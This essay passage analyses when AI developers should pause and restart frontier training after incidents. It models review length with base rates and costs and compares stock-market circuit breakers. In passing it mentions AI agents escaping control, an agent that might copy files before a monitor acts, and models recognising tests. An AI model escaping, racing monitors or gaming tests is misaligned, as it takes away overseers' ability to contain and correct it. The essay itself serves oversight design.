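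Competition is the reason companies most readily give for not stopping. If a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most powerful systems first, in which case the pause would have made the world less safe. This fear is reasonable when the two developers are close and the pause is long. If a company leads by 60 days, an 11-day pause uses up less than a fifth of its lead, but six such pauses in a row would use up all of it.

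The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its competitors. Any developer can believe this about itself, but one that has just lost control of its agents has less reason to believe it than before.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This avoids a sacrifice that might achieve nothing, but it gives the least protection when the race is closest. If three companies are within a month of one another and all follow the same rule, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer to.

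In June the company called for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so it did not oppose pauses in general. A developer can refuse to pause alone and support a pause by all developers without contradicting itself.

In August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to avoid delay. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some of its riskier training, so it was not simply moving ahead while OpenAI was paused.

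Investors may also punish a company for continuing. Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack to affect its share price when it lists. A second break-in after a hasty restart could cost it far more than two weeks of lost training. Market pressure therefore doesn't always favour a quick restart, though investors can see a missed product launch and can't be sure that a delay prevented an accident.

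Many people in the industry respond to the fear of rivals by proposing that companies slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune. The leading developers signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development.

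Suppose a pause costs each of two companies $50 million in idle machines, and a company that pauses alone loses another $500 million because its rival pulls ahead. Pausing alone would then cost a company $550 million, compared with $50 million if both paused. An agreement to pause together would remove the competitive loss, but machines would still sit idle and customers would still have to wait. Each company would also be tempted to keep training secretly, since it could take the lead while the other paused. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, but outsiders can't yet see inside a research cluster well enough to tell.

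Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should give companies enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. That would waste less time than a fixed delay but would be harder to check, because an inspector can count days more easily than she can judge whether two companies have met the same standard.

China tried something close to a joint halt after the Wuhan stoppage, although the government imposed it. In April, regulators suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and new permits for the whole driverless-taxi industry, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze prevented Chinese competitors from taking advantage of the investigation into Baidu to expand with new permits, but it also delayed firms that had caused no stoppage. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after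 system failure* (2026) reported that Baidu's shares fell 3.9% on the news and its rivals' shares fell by less.

Chinese authorities finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and began issuing robotaxi permits again, city by city, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The report links this decision partly to China's competition with the United States, where the freeze had never applied. An agreement among AI companies in one country would face the same pressure from abroad. That pressure would be strongest near the end of a long halt, when reviewers most need to be free to say the system isn't ready.

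## How long should a halt last?

An extra hour of review is worth its cost only if it makes a bad restart less likely or less harmful. A simple model can use this principle to calculate how many hours a review should last. The inputs below are all invented for illustration, including the waiting cost of $200,000 an hour from the earlier example of 100,000 idle accelerators.

### How likely is a real fault?

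The value of a review depends first on the chance that the alert is true, which can be low even with a good monitor, as in the earlier example where only about 9% of halted sessions contained a violation. Let b be the chance of a real fault before the alert, d the chance that the monitor catches a fault, and f the chance that it flags a healthy job. The chance of a fault given an alert is then:

p = bd / (bd + f(1 − b))

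Suppose one job in 1,000 is faulty (b = 0.001), the monitor catches 90% of faults (d = 0.9), and it flags 1% of healthy jobs (f = 0.01). Out of a million jobs, it flags 900 faulty ones and 9,990 healthy ones, so p, the share of flagged jobs that are faulty, is about 8.3%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' theorem to computer security. Its example is a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that flagged all of those records could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of the others if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

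Axelsson found that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate when faults are rare, and the same is true here. A monitor that caught every fault would raise p only to 9.1%, while one that flagged a tenth as many healthy jobs would raise it to 47%. Both b and f must also be measured over the same unit, because p would be meaningless if a company measured faults per job and false alarms per hour.

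*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same difficulty by analysing policies based on a waiting time, which also has to be set after an AI halt.

### How many hours of review are worthwhile?

Let L be the harm from restarting with the fault still present, c the hourly cost of waiting, and r the share of the risk that a review removes. A review of t hours pays for itself if:

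ct < rpL

With L at $100 million, restarting immediately has an expected harm of about $8.3 million. A review that removes 80% of that harm is worth about $6.6 million, which is the cost of 33 hours of waiting at $200,000 an hour. Decision theorists call this worth the value of information, though here it also includes the value of fixing whatever the review finds.

The 33 hours are a break-even point, so a company that waited that long would gain nothing over restarting immediately. The best time to restart is earlier, because reviewers usually find the obvious problems first and each later hour adds less. One model of the share of risk removed after t hours is r(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means a slower review. If τ is 10 hours, the review removes 63% of the risk in the first 10 hours and 86% in the first 20.

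Reviewers should continue until another hour would remove less expected harm than it costs. Expected harm falls at a rate of (pL/τ)e^(−t/τ) per hour. Setting that equal to c gives the best stopping time:

t = τ ln(pL / cτ)

With the same figures, this comes to about 14 hours. If L is $10 billion, a hundred times higher, it comes to about 60 hours, because each tenfold increase in L adds about 23 hours. A company that can estimate the harm only to the nearest factor of ten can therefore still plan its review to within about a day.

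For small enough harms, the formula gives a review time of zero. In this example, that happens when L is below about $24 million, because even the first hour of review would cost more than it saved. The threshold would be much lower for a single small job that costs almost nothing to leave idle, although the reviewers' time would then be the main cost.

If good records and practised staff sped up the review, cutting τ from 10 hours to 5, the best wait would fall from 14 hours to about 11, and the expected harm that remains at the restart would fall from $2 million to $1 million. A more accurate monitor would make each halt longer but reduce the total waiting time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best wait for each alert would rise from 14 hours to about 32, but the monitor would raise about 1,900 alerts per million jobs instead of 10,900, so the total waiting time would fall by about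 60%.

### Where the model can mislead

Nobody knows L in advance. If it has a 90% chance of being $100 million and a 10% chance of being $10 billion, the average is $1.09 billion and the best wait is about 38 hours. A reviewer who planned for the most likely case would wait only 14 hours. Because the unlikely case largely determines the best wait, a company should put some effort into estimating how bad a failure could be.

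Restarting too early can also cause irreversible harm, such as a death or the release of stolen data, whereas a company that waits can still restart later. Economists give waiting extra value in such cases because it keeps a choice open while people learn more. For the worst outcomes, it may make no sense to put a price on L. The company could instead set a maximum acceptable chance of a fault and keep reviewing until the chance falls to that level. With τ at 10 hours, going from 8.3% to 0.1% would take about 44 hours.

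A developer that counts only its own losses, like the run's owner in the earlier example, will set L too low. If other people would bear $90 million of the $100 million loss, the developer would calculate that it should restart immediately instead of after 14 hours.

Repeated alerts can also mislead, because false positives are often related. A second alert would raise the best wait to about 38 hours if it were independent of the first, but only to about 19 hours if half of the healthy jobs that triggered one false alert would trigger another. Engineers therefore need to know how often the monitor repeats false alerts on the same kind of job.

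The assumption about r is probably the weakest part of the model. Some reviews remove no risk however long they run, like the day of testing that failed to reproduce the Therac-25's fault at Tyler. If a review could never remove more than 30% of the risk, the formula would give about two hours, but only because further review would not be worth the delay. The chance of a fault would still be about 7.8%, and the model leaves out the option of not restarting. Before relying on this result, a company should compare the harm still expected with the value of continuing the job. If the harm is greater, the company needs a different remedy, such as a fresh run or tighter containment, which reduces L.

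With τ at 10 hours, the best wait under the model would almost never be as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. But that pause followed a confirmed escape, so p was close to 1, and engineers had to build new controls as well as read logs. If τ was 100 hours and waiting cost the same $200,000 an hour, 11 days would be the best wait for an L of about $280 million. OpenAI has published none of these figures, so the calculation shows only that an 11-day pause could be reasonable.

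### Timed halts in the stock market

Stock exchanges use a much simpler rule. When prices fall far enough, trading stops for a fixed time and then restarts. These market-wide circuit breakers differ from trading firms' kill switches, which stop a single firm and have no timer.

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces how the exchanges changed the rule. At first, a fall of 250 points stopped trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. In 1996 the exchanges halved those times because better technology let them handle large imbalances of orders faster, which in effect made τ smaller.

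The circuit breakers first stopped trading at 2:36 pm on 27 October 1997, after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, but prices fell again until a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low, because the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and there was little sign of a shortage of buyers.

Under the present rule, US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls 7% from the previous trading day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 pm. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

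| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but they never reached the 13% threshold. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so some of the calming would probably have happened anyway. The group's members were also judging their own rule, since they were the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large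 trading and investment firms.

China's stock market circuit breakers lasted four days. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. The breakers closed the market early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time after only 13 minutes, as Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, explaining that "the negative effect is bigger than the positive one", as quoted in FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness*.

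China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, a small further fall would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry.

### Do timed halts calm trading or hasten it?

Economists call this rush the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that traders who expect a halt will trade earlier, which can make prices move more. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of investors who fear being stuck with shares during a halt. These investors sell as the threshold approaches, which makes the halt more likely. In data on US stock-index futures (contracts that track the index) from 2013 to 2020, price swings grew faster as the market neared a halt, which fits the model.

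Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that thresholds should be wider in markets where prices normally move more, and that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the size of a fall. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and thinks the market might have managed without the halts.

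Studies of the actual halts disagree. For March 2020, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found bigger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. For Shanghai, *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found a clear magnet effect as prices fell, meaning that they moved faster towards the level that triggers a halt as they got closer to it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices in reaching their new level. According to Global Trading's summary, a paper by the exchanges' own trade body found instead that traders hold back just before a halt.

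Halts in single shares are far more common, so researchers have more cases to compare. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared 1,513 five-minute pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq with similar price moves from before the pause rule existed. The pauses helped traders find a new price level, but prices swung more, both beforehand and for up to half an hour afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath concluded that having a pause mattered more than its length, because traders found the new level soon after the pause began. In Europe, *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found smaller price swings after halts, though trading became more expensive.

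Tokyo's trading pauses have no fixed length. A pause ends as soon as new orders bring the price back within an allowed range, which the exchange widens every three minutes until then. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) estimated that these pauses reduced price swings over the next half hour by about 31%. Traders used the time to place orders against the price move, reversing about 14% of it before trading resumed. The pauses helped less when people would most want them, which is when volatile shares have recently fallen, especially if the whole market is falling.

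Tokyo's better result may not be due to its flexible ending, because the two studies also covered different kinds of shares and used different methods. In Tokyo, paused shares did swing more afterwards, but the news that caused the pause also caused the swings, so a simple comparison would have given the wrong answer. The exchange sets its limits in yen, so some shares need a smaller percentage move than others to trigger a pause, and Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to avoid the problem. Comparisons of long and short AI halts will face the same difficulty, since companies presumably keep their most worrying systems stopped the longest.

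An AI agent that had learned what triggers a halt might also rush, for example by copying files before the monitor could act. The market studies are not evidence that agents do this, but engineers could check whether risky activity increases just before halts.

### When a timer, a test or a person should end a halt

A timed halt works only if the situation improves as time passes. In a stock market it often does, because buyers use the halt to read the news and place orders. But a halt can still be too short. In the simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a circuit breaker "just waits for time to pass" while the period of mistaken orders continues. If the halt is shorter than that period, trading resumes before the mistaken orders stop.

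Restarting an AI system on a timer is suitable when the fault will pass by itself and a wrong restart would do little harm. For instance, an agent that stops because an outside service is overloaded could try again after ten minutes. A fault in a model's training or in its network restrictions will remain until someone fixes it.

A test is better when engineers know the cause and can check the repair from outside the system. If a job stopped because a network filter was switched off, software could confirm that the filter is on and blocks traffic, then let the job continue, so the halt would last only as long as the repair. US exchanges partly combine the two methods, since the 15 minutes must pass and each share's main exchange must then reopen trading in it, usually through an auction that finds a price. They also rehearse the restart, and the working group recommended that designated firms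 take part in a yearly test and confirm that they can process the messages that resume trading.

Tests are less trustworthy when the model could recognise them or when the failure involved the monitor that would do the checking. In those cases, a person should decide whether to restart the system. A person should also decide when nobody knows the cause of the failure or when a mistake would hurt people outside the company. That person should still consider test results, and a failed test should be enough to keep the system off.

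A timer can still be useful in these serious cases if it sets a deadline for a decision rather than for a restart. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works roughly like this before a halt, because the activity stops if responders run out of time. During a halt, a company could use the model to set a review period, such as the 14 hours in the example. If the reviewers had no answer by then, the system would stay off and the decision would pass to someone more senior. That person should ask the reviewers what another day could realistically find. If they have no good answer, the remaining options are to restart under conditions that would contain the fault or not to restart at all.
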